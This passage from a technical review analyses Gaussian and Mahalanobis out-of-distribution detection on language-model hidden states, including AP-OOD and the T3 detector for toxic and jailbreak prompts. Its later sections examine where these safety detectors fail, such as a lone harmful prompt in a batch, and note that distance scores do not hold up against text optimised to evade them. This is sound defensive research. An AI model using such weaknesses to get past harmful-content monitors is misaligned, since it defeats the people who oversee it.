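The first term makes the distances of familiar texts small, and the second prevents the trivial solution of shrinking every query to zero. The language model stays frozen. In the full version, each head can have several queries, and the softmax runs over all combinations of tokens and queries.

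### Results on summarisation and translation

Hofmann and colleagues used the same kind of BBC summarisation model as Ren and colleagues, with 100,000 reference texts. The table shows FPR95 on the articles (with in-distribution as the positive class) and the mean AUROC, both as percentages.

| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | Mean FPR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
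| Mahalanobis distance | 92.16 | 64.02 | 2.43 | 0.17 | 39.69 | 88.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.39 | 88.49 | 51.26 | 3.09 | 60.56 | 80.38 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.20 | 36.05 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 27.84 | 91.60 |
| AP-OOD | 12.88 | 5.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.67 | 98.91 |

AP-OOD improves detection most on news from other publishers, where the plain Gaussian is weakest. On the model's summaries, AP-OOD's mean FPR95 was 16.26%, compared with 32.33% for Deep SVDD and 41.51% for the Mahalanobis distance.

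On English–French translation, the methods perform much more similarly. For the English input, the mean AUROC was 70.96% for the Mahalanobis distance, 71.00% for nearest neighbours, 69.72% for Deep SVDD and 74.81% for AP-OOD. Even AP-OOD had a mean FPR95 of 75.25%. One possible reason is that averaging over a single sentence loses less information than averaging over a whole article. Some of the test sets also resemble the training data, as the earlier results on legal text showed.

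Hofmann and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, a small model that generates text from left to right. AP-OOD reached a mean AUROC of 86.67%, compared with 77.59% for perplexity and 67.81% for the Mahalanobis distance. On posts from the forum 4chan, AP-OOD reached 87.97%, while the Mahalanobis distance was below chance at 35.27%. Hofmann and colleagues leave larger language models to future work.

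AP-OOD can also learn from example outliers by increasing their distances. With 10,000 web pages as outliers, its mean FPR95 on the articles fell to 0.11%. With the same pages, logistic regression reached 0.97% and the relative Mahalanobis distance 22.75%. AP-OOD takes 6.6 milliseconds for a batch of 32 texts, compared with 0.5 for the Mahalanobis distance and 28 for the summarisation model's encoder.

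### Better pooling or a richer density?

AP-OOD changes both the pooling and how the detector chooses its directions, so either could explain the gain. The number of parameters is unlikely to explain it. Hofmann and colleagues gave AP-OOD as many parameters as the covariance matrix has entries, about a million for 1,024 coordinates, although only about half of those entries are distinct because the matrix is symmetric. A version with 16 times as many parameters, trained on more articles, raised the mean AUROC only from 98.91% to 99.40%.

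Multiple queries per head aren't essential either. With 1,024 heads and one query each, the mean FPR95 on the articles was 5.72%. This version has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance apart from the pooling.

AP-OOD's mean FPR95 rises from 3.96% at $\beta=0.25$ to 58.64% at $\beta=0$. This comparison exaggerates what pooling contributes, because AP-OOD with $\beta=0$ does much worse than the Mahalanobis distance, which has a mean FPR95 of 39.69%.

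The loss function helps explain this. With $\beta=0$ and one query per head, the loss for each head is $w^\top\Sigma w-\log\lVert w\rVert^2$. For a given direction, the lowest loss is 1 plus the logarithm of the variance along it, so training pulls every head towards the same smallest-variance direction. Fitting a Gaussian by maximum likelihood uses the log determinant of all the directions together, which keeps them from converging on the same one.

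The figures for $\beta=0.25$ match the version with 256 heads and four queries each, which makes the comparison even less fair. With $\beta=0$, such a head depends only on the average of its queries, so the detector covers at most 256 of the 1,024 directions. Training can also lower the loss without limit by enlarging queries that cancel each other out.

Even so, pooling seems to explain most of the gain. The new loss makes detection worse without attention pooling, so it can't produce the gain by itself. Deep SVDD, which fits a more flexible function to averaged vectors, closes only about a third of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and AP-OOD.

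Hofmann and colleagues also used outliers, in this case web pages, to choose AP-OOD's $\beta$ and number of queries, even for the version they call unsupervised. The Mahalanobis distance has no such settings. As $\beta$ increases from 0.25 to 2, the mean FPR95 on the articles rises from 3.96% to 18.16%, though they describe performance as relatively insensitive to $\beta$ over that range. AP-OOD still beat the Mahalanobis distance on the articles at every positive $\beta$ they tried, so the choice of $\beta$ can't explain the whole gain. On the summaries, it did worse than the Mahalanobis distance at the smallest positive $\beta$.

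The experiments don't show that attention is necessary, because they include no Gaussian that scores tokens separately. Such a detector would solve the two-token example, and Vazhentsev and colleagues found that token-level scores worked better than pooled ones for judging answers. The two-token demonstration also uses a weighting based on Euclidean distance, unlike the main experiments. On the summarisation articles, that weighting had a mean FPR95 of 46.68%, worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance. When Hofmann and colleagues examined which tokens the heads focused on, they found it hard to trace a summary's oddness to one or a few tokens.

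### Two Mahalanobis results for the same summaries

On summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.4% in the 2022 study but only 62.67% in the AP-OOD paper. Results for other detection scores on the same dataset help explain the difference. All figures are AUROC in percent.

| Score on CNN/DailyMail | Ren and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
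| Article: plain distance | 65.1 | 69.0 |
| Summary: plain distance | 94.4 | 62.7 |
| Summary: relative distance | 95.8 | 93.4 |
| Summary: logistic regression | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| Summary: perplexity | 42.4 | 41.7 |

Only the plain distance on summaries differs greatly. The two models' summaries therefore probably differ little, and the likely cause is the reference Gaussian.

Ren and colleagues fitted that Gaussian to human-written summaries of BBC articles, while Hofmann and colleagues fitted it to the model's own summaries of BBC articles. The model's typical failures, such as repetition, stand out against human-written summaries. Generated summaries contain some of these failures, which increases the variance in the directions associated with them and reduces the distance of new failures.

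Sample size can't explain the drop, because Hofmann and colleagues had ten times as many reference texts. Differences in the trained model or in how it generated the summaries may contribute, since perplexity's score on Newsroom summaries also fell, from 66.5% to 52.9%. Refitting the newer study's Gaussian to human-written summaries would settle the question.

The choice of reference summaries also affects how large AP-OOD's advantage looks. On the four datasets both studies used, the plain Gaussian with human-written references had a mean AUROC of 96.2% on summaries, while AP-OOD, trained on generated summaries, had 96.4%. The models and test samples aren't identical, but AP-OOD's lead on summaries may come largely from the weaker reference text given to the Gaussian. On articles, the two studies report similar Mahalanobis results, so AP-OOD's advantage there is more convincing.

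## Why one Gaussian is often enough, and where it fails

A single Gaussian describes hidden states only crudely, but more flexible detectors, such as the sparse-feature detectors of Chen and colleagues, often do only slightly better.

### The encoder does most of the work

A single Gaussian may work well because the encoder, a large network, has already turned differences in topic, style and grammar into differences in vector position. If so, changing the encoder should matter more than changing the density model. Results in *Trust The Typical*, a February 2026 paper that treats harmful text as out-of-distribution, fit this prediction. Across six benchmarks of toxic text, replacing a single Gaussian with a mixture of eight raised the average AUROC from 0.662 to 0.665. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter encoder with an 8-billion-parameter one raised the mixture's average to 0.736. The comparison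 somewhat favours the encoder because the eight Gaussians shared one covariance matrix.

A Gaussian can fail to detect an anomaly even with a good encoder, because the relevant information may not give the input's hidden state an unusual position. For example, RoBERTa's predictions identified commonsense anomalies that a Gaussian fitted to the same network's hidden states did not.

Flexible models also have more to estimate, which probably explains why sixteen Gaussians did worse than eight on BLiMP. But a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Müller and Hein fitted detectors to ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. At the threshold that passes 95% of familiar images, nearest neighbours wrongly accepted 48.9% of the OOD images, averaged over 44 models, compared with 42.5% for the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. Their nearest-neighbour method ignores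 covariances, and that may matter more here than sample size.

### What averaging over tokens does

By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent values is close to Gaussian even when the values are not. If a coordinate has a skewness of 2 across single tokens, its average over 100 independent tokens has a skewness of 0.2. Mean pooling could therefore make the vectors fit a Gaussian better.

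Tokens from one text are not independent, however. We can write each token vector as $h_i = t + e_i$, where $t$ is the part that all tokens of the text share, such as its topic and style, and $e_i$ varies from token to token. The pooled vector is

$$z = t + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} e_i$$

Only the second term becomes Gaussian, and it also shrinks. If $t$ accounts for 10% of the variance of single tokens, it accounts for 97% of the variance of averages over 300 tokens. The distribution of these averages then depends almost entirely on the mix of topics and styles in the reference text, and unrelated topics still form separate clusters.

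Differences in text length also cause a departure from a single Gaussian. The second term has 30 times as much variance in a text of 10 tokens as in a text of 300, so short but ordinary texts tend to get high scores when most of the reference texts are long.

The experiments also suggest that averaging isn't the main reason the Gaussian works well. It did well on BLiMP with single tokens, and Vazhentsev and colleagues got better results from token-level scores than from pooled vectors. Most of AP-OOD's gain on news articles seems to come from replacing the plain average.

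### The ranking can be right when the density is wrong

A detector only has to rank texts correctly. The multivariate t distribution, for example, produces far more extreme vectors than a Gaussian does. Its density is

$$p(x) \propto \left(1+\frac{d^2(x)}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+D)/2}$$

where a smaller $\nu$ means more extreme vectors, and $d^2$ uses a matrix proportional to the covariance. The density falls whenever $d^2$ rises, so the squared Mahalanobis distance ranks the vectors perfectly, even though the Gaussian density may be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The same is true of any distribution whose density falls outwards along ellipsoids of the same shape.

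But ranking vectors correctly by density doesn't ensure good detection. In the earlier example, an anomaly added 78 to the squared distance in 768 dimensions, and the AUROC was about 0.91 with Gaussian vectors. If the squared distances of ordinary vectors also vary by a random factor with a standard deviation of 20%, the standard deviation of ordinary scores rises from 39 to about 159, and the AUROC falls to about 0.64.

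### What the maximum-entropy argument proves

Among all densities with a given mean and covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, call it a good default for this reason. Choosing it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the mean and covariance.

The proof also shows the argument's limit. Let $p$ be the true density and $q$ the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance matrix. Since $\log q$ is quadratic in $x$, it has the same average under $p$ as under $q$. The difference in entropy is therefore

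$$H(q)-H(p) = \int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx \;\ge\; 0$$

The integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly $q$ fits $p$. The argument proves that the divergence can't be negative, but it may be large. In the earlier example with half the vectors around −5 and half around 5, the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 26 has the highest possible entropy for that variance, 0.94 nats above the true distribution's.

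### How well the Gaussian fits

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues looked for the coordinates of BERT's vectors that carry grammatical information by fitting a separate Gaussian to the vectors for each grammatical value, such as past tense, in 36 languages. They accept that the vectors are unlikely to be Gaussian. Their estimate of the information about an attribute sometimes fell as they added coordinates, but an extra coordinate can't reduce the true amount. Either a bad fit or overfitting could cause this. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found similar drops and attributes them to coordinates that a Gaussian describes badly. Its classifiers did far better than the Gaussian one with many coordinates.

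Müller and Hein more directly connect how well a Gaussian fits to how well it detects unusual inputs. Under a Gaussian model with many coordinates, the squared length of a vector should stay close to $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert\mu\rVert^2$. In the image model SwinV2, lengths varied far more than the Gaussian predicts, both within and between classes. A detector using Mahalanobis distance on SwinV2's vectors accepted 58.2% of a set of OOD images showing unfamiliar objects. It accepted 31.3% when it used vectors from a less accurate image classifier whose vector lengths roughly matched the prediction.

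In SwinV2, the score largely tracked vector length. Images with short vectors got low scores, familiar or not, which helps explain why the Mahalanobis distance often misses single-colour images. Dividing every vector by its length also reduced SwinV2's 58.2% to 31.3%. Over all 44 models and five OOD datasets, the average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. All but three models improved, and two of those three came from a training method that already gave well-behaved lengths. A poorly fitting Gaussian can therefore make detection much worse, even though a detector only needs to rank inputs.

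How far this carries over to text probably depends on the model. The LayerNorm in BERT and RoBERTa leaves little variation in the length of token vectors before pooling. Llama-3 normalises the input to each block, so the hidden states between layers can differ much more in length. Mean pooling adds some variation in both cases, because token vectors that point in different directions partly cancel.

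### Easy benchmarks and the dispute over fine-tuning

A Gaussian can look as good as other detectors when a benchmark is so easy that every method succeeds, or so hard that every method fails. Many benchmarks are easy because their OOD text comes from another genre or domain, which almost any detector can recognise. *Trust The Typical* describes a test that used mathematics problems as reference text and writing on philosophy, literature or cooking as OOD text. Nearly all methods did extremely well, including a plain Gaussian mixture. The paper also tested pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95, and no method did much better than chance.

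The type of OOD text probably also explains a disagreement about fine-tuning. Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on the supported intents consistently improved detection. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested eight pairs of in-distribution and OOD datasets and found that pre-trained models needed no fine-tuning. When the domain changed, distance-based detection with the pre-trained models was near-perfect, with an FPR95 of 0% in many cases, and strongly outperformed detection with the fine-tuned versions.

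The two results are compatible. A pre-trained model already places different domains far apart, but it is not trained to separate supported from unsupported requests to the same assistant until it is fine-tuned on the intents. This fits the 2021 results of Ren and colleagues, in which fine-tuning BERT on intents greatly improved detection with the plain distance. For a change of domain, *Trust The Typical* cites Uppaal and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning breaks up the cluster each domain forms, so OOD text can fall into the gaps.

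Results on newer left-to-right language models don't settle whether one Gaussian is enough. Chen and colleagues found a single Gaussian useful but not near-perfect on such models, and they didn't compare them with models fine-tuned on the safe text. *Trust The Typical* argues that simple distances work well on large language models because their embeddings spread evenly in all directions. Hidden states in general can't be spread this evenly, because Chakraborty and colleagues found a single dominant direction in middle layers.

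### Distances from the mean in *Trust The Typical*

The detector in *Trust The Typical* learns from safe text and flags anything that differs from it. The paper starts from the fact that nearly all vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell around the mean, and hardly any lie near the mean itself, where the density is highest. With 1,024 independent coordinates of variance 1, for example, the distance from the mean averages about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The paper calls the region that contains most of the vectors the typical set.

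To test this on text, the researchers embedded 10,000 safe texts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, and measured each vector's Euclidean distance from the mean. The distances closely followed the predicted distribution, with an $R^2$ above 0.99 between sorted observed and predicted values.

This is weak evidence that the embeddings are Gaussian. Sorted values from many single-peaked distributions would give a high $R^2$, and vectors bunched in a few places on the shell would have the same distances as vectors spread evenly over it. The detector also scales every embedding to length 1. If the measurement used these scaled embeddings, then

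$$\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 = 1+\lVert\mu\rVert^2-2\mu^\top x$$

and the distance depends only on the vector's position along the direction of the mean. It then carries no information about the other 1,023 dimensions.

The paper next compared 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic embeddings. Euclidean distance from the mean separated them with an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance with 0.944. The comparison did not include a diagonal covariance matrix, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from correlations.

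### Counting neighbours

The paper's own detector, T3, replaces the distance from the mean with four features based on nearest neighbours. Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be the reference vectors, and let $B(x_i)$ be the ball around $x_i$ that extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among them. For a new text $y$, let $B'(y)$ be the ball that extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other texts in the test batch. The features are

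$$\text{precision}=\mathbb{1}\Bigl[y\in\bigcup_i B(x_i)\Bigr],\qquad \text{density}=\frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[y\in B(x_i)]$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[x_i\in B'(y)],\qquad \text{coverage}=\mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{some } x_i\in B'(y)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Precision and density measure whether the new text lies close to reference texts, compared with how close those are to each other. Recall and coverage measure whether reference texts lie as close to the new text as other texts in its batch do.

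T3 computes these features with three embedding models, which gives 12 numbers per text that describe the text's neighbourhood rather than its position. It then fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to the numbers from safe texts.

The table compares both versions with Gaussian methods applied directly to the embeddings. All figures are AUROC. The first four benchmarks contain toxic or hateful text, and the others mostly contain harmful requests.

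| Benchmark | Single Gaussian | Mixture of eight | Relative distance | T3 with mixture | T3 with SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.726 | 0.728 | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| HatEval | 0.701 | 0.703 | 0.612 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.626 | 0.630 | 0.564 | 0.928 | 0.968 |
| CivilComments | 0.623 | 0.625 | 0.556 | 0.925 | 0.968 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.536 | 0.538 | 0.482 | 0.759 | 0.862 |
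| HarmBench | 0.415 | 0.416 | 0.485 | 0.758 | 0.810 |
| AdvBench | 0.272 | 0.274 | 0.358 | 0.968 | 0.958 |
| BeaverTails | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.357 | 0.728 | 0.608 |
| XSTest | 0.229 | 0.230 | 0.373 | 0.679 | 0.580 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.224 | 0.225 | 0.387 | 0.828 | 0.759 |

The relative distance was not tested fairly. The researchers fitted its reference Gaussian to a random subset of the safe text and its background Gaussian to the whole set. Both Gaussians therefore estimate the same distribution, so subtracting one distance from the other nearly cancels them and leaves mostly a noisy copy of the plain distance. The results are consistent with this, as the relative distance's AUROC was closer to 0.5 than the single Gaussian's on all 12 of the paper's toxicity and attack benchmarks.

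### Why the Mahalanobis results differ

An AUROC of 0.944 on toxic text is hard to reconcile with the values of 0.62 to 0.73 in the table. The paper doesn't discuss the difference, but its appendix suggests some possible causes.

One is the reference text. The benchmark detectors used about 40,000 texts from several sources, which form a wider cloud than Alpaca alone. According to the main text, the sources were Alpaca and two similar datasets, Dolly and OpenAssistant, and contained nothing toxic. But the appendix adds HH-RLHF, and elsewhere the paper says that even its preferred responses contain lists of profanities. Toxic reference text increases the variance in the directions that would otherwise reveal toxic text.

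The paper mentions no held-out texts for this comparison, so the safe texts used to compute the 0.944 may also have been used to fit the Gaussian. With 10,000 vectors and 1,024 coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 1,024 for the fitted vectors and about 1,141 for new vectors from the same Gaussian. The standard deviations are only about 43 and 53, so the distance would separate new safe texts from the fitted ones with an AUROC of about 0.96. Euclidean distance has almost none of this bias. Much of the gap between 0.944 and 0.733 could therefore be an artefact, and scoring new safe texts from the same source would show whether it is.

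### A lone outlier in the batch

T3's results depend on which other texts are in the test batch. When a batch contains many similar toxic texts, they are each other's nearest neighbours, so the ball $B'(y)$ around each one is small and contains no reference text. Recall and coverage are then zero.

Suppose a batch of $n$ texts contains one harmful prompt, and the other $n-1$ texts come from the same distribution as the reference text. A reference text is as likely to be close to the harmful prompt as an ordinary text in the batch is, so it lies inside $B'(y)$ with probability $k/n$, the same as if $y$ were harmless. Recall and coverage have the same distribution in both cases, so they provide no information about a lone outlier, however far away it is.

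The paper's tests of separate features show how much this matters. On four benchmarks, recall and coverage alone had AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.999, with an FPR95 of at most 4%. Precision and density alone had AUROCs of 0.949 to 0.967 and an FPR95 of 21% to 35%. Where harmful prompts are rare, performance should be closer to that of precision and density. The paper integrated T3 into software that serves language models, but measured only speed there.

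Precision and density still did much better than the Gaussian on toxic text. Some of this advantage may come from using three embedding models. But ordinary nearest-neighbour distance, with one model, also beat the single Gaussian on all six toxicity benchmarks, by 0.08 to 0.18. When the reference text comes from several sources, closeness to individual texts seems more informative than distance from their common mean.

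The paper's FPR95 figures seem to give the share of harmful texts that the detector misses when 95% of safe ones pass. The paper describes FPR95 as the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged, but in a test with 46 jailbreaks its value was 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46.

### Is it detecting harm or the dataset?

In most of these tests, the safe and harmful texts come from different datasets. OffensEval and HatEval consist of tweets, whereas the safe texts are instructions and chatbot conversations. A detector that recognised only the style of tweets would do very well on both tweet datasets, but it would also flag polite tweets.

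OR-Bench is a better check because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark. The researchers fitted the detectors to 3,500 safe prompts and tested them on 1,500 other safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. T3 had an AUROC of 0.911 with the mixture and 0.934 with the SVM, compared with 0.753 for the plain mixture. T3 therefore detects more than the source of the text. However, toxic prompts made up over a quarter of the test set, which could still have helped recall and coverage. On HH-RLHF, which also takes both classes from one source, T3 performed at chance.

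The test with 46 jailbreaks used prompts that disguise harmful requests as study questions. T3 separated them from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, but the safe prompts came from Dolly, so the score could partly reflect differences between the prompt sources.

### Unusual, harmful and false

On AdvBench, harmful requests were usually closer to the mean than safe text was. Most AdvBench prompts are short, plainly worded commands, much like the instructions in Alpaca, while the safe text also includes long and eccentric conversations. A small distance from the mean can correctly reflect a request's ordinary form, but it doesn't show that the request is safe. Reversing the score would not help, because it would then fail on toxic posts. Distance and density scores also give no guarantee against an adversary who optimises a text to evade them.

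False statements pose a different problem, since a model can produce them fluently and in a familiar style. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two OOD scores from image classification to this task. They treat each possible next token as a class. The better score measures how far the final hidden state $z$ is from the point where the model would prefer another token:

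$$\tilde D(z,c)=\frac{\bigl|(w_{\hat c}-w_c)^\top z+(b_{\hat c}-b_c)\bigr|}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert}$$

Here $\hat c$ is the model's preferred token, $c$ is an alternative, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the output layer. Liu and colleagues divide this quantity by the distance of $z$ from an estimated mean, then average the result over likely alternatives and the generated tokens. A small average indicates a likely error.

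On commonsense questions answered by Llama-3.2-3B, this score had an AUROC of 69.2% at its best setting, compared with 63.2% for perplexity. The other score also requires a mean hidden state. Its AUROC was 62.8% when the mean was estimated from the dataset's training questions and 66.1% when the origin was used instead. Both scores measure how strongly the hidden state favors the chosen token over others, which is different from how rare the hidden state is, because a very common hidden state can lie close to the boundary between two tokens.

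Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how much hidden states add to a baseline that combines the question, the answer, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. In one task, the model had to supply identifiers for known cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer containing an invented identifier counted as wrong. The other task was a multiple-choice cybersecurity test. They trained the classifiers on answers labelled right or wrong. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC.

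| Task | Model | Baseline | Hidden state alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 |
| Identifiers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 |

On the identifier task, hidden states do very well alone but add at most 0.004 AUROC to the baseline. There is little left to gain, since the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The gain is larger on multiple choice, but part of Llama's gain came from an incomplete baseline. When Li, Ma and Wang added the full text of Llama's responses to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. A Gaussian distance uses the same hidden states without labels, so it would probably add less.

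### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect density estimate would not give a unique ranking. Linear changes of coordinates leave the full-covariance ranking unchanged, but nonlinear ones can alter the ranking by true density. If $y=g(x)$ for an invertible function $g$ with matrix of derivatives $J(x)$, then

$$p_Y(y)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|\det J(x)|}$$

When the determinant varies from place to place, changing coordinates can change which of two points is more typical. Suppose a coordinate $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$, so that $x = 0.3$ is less typical than $x = 0.9$. In the coordinate $x^2$, the density is 1 everywhere, so the two points are equally typical. In the coordinate $x^4$, the density is $1/(2x^2)$, so $x = 0.9$ is less typical than $x = 0.3$.

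A text is a discrete sequence of tokens, so its probability doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates, but the density of its hidden state does. Each layer of a language model transforms the hidden states nonlinearly, so two layers can rank the same texts differently even if we know both densities exactly, and in general neither ranking is the correct one.

The ratio of two densities avoids this problem because a change of coordinates divides the reference density and the background density by the same determinant, which cancels. This is a theoretical advantage of subtracting a background distance. In practice, the fitted Gaussians are only approximations, and refitting them after a nonlinear change of coordinates can still alter the ranking.
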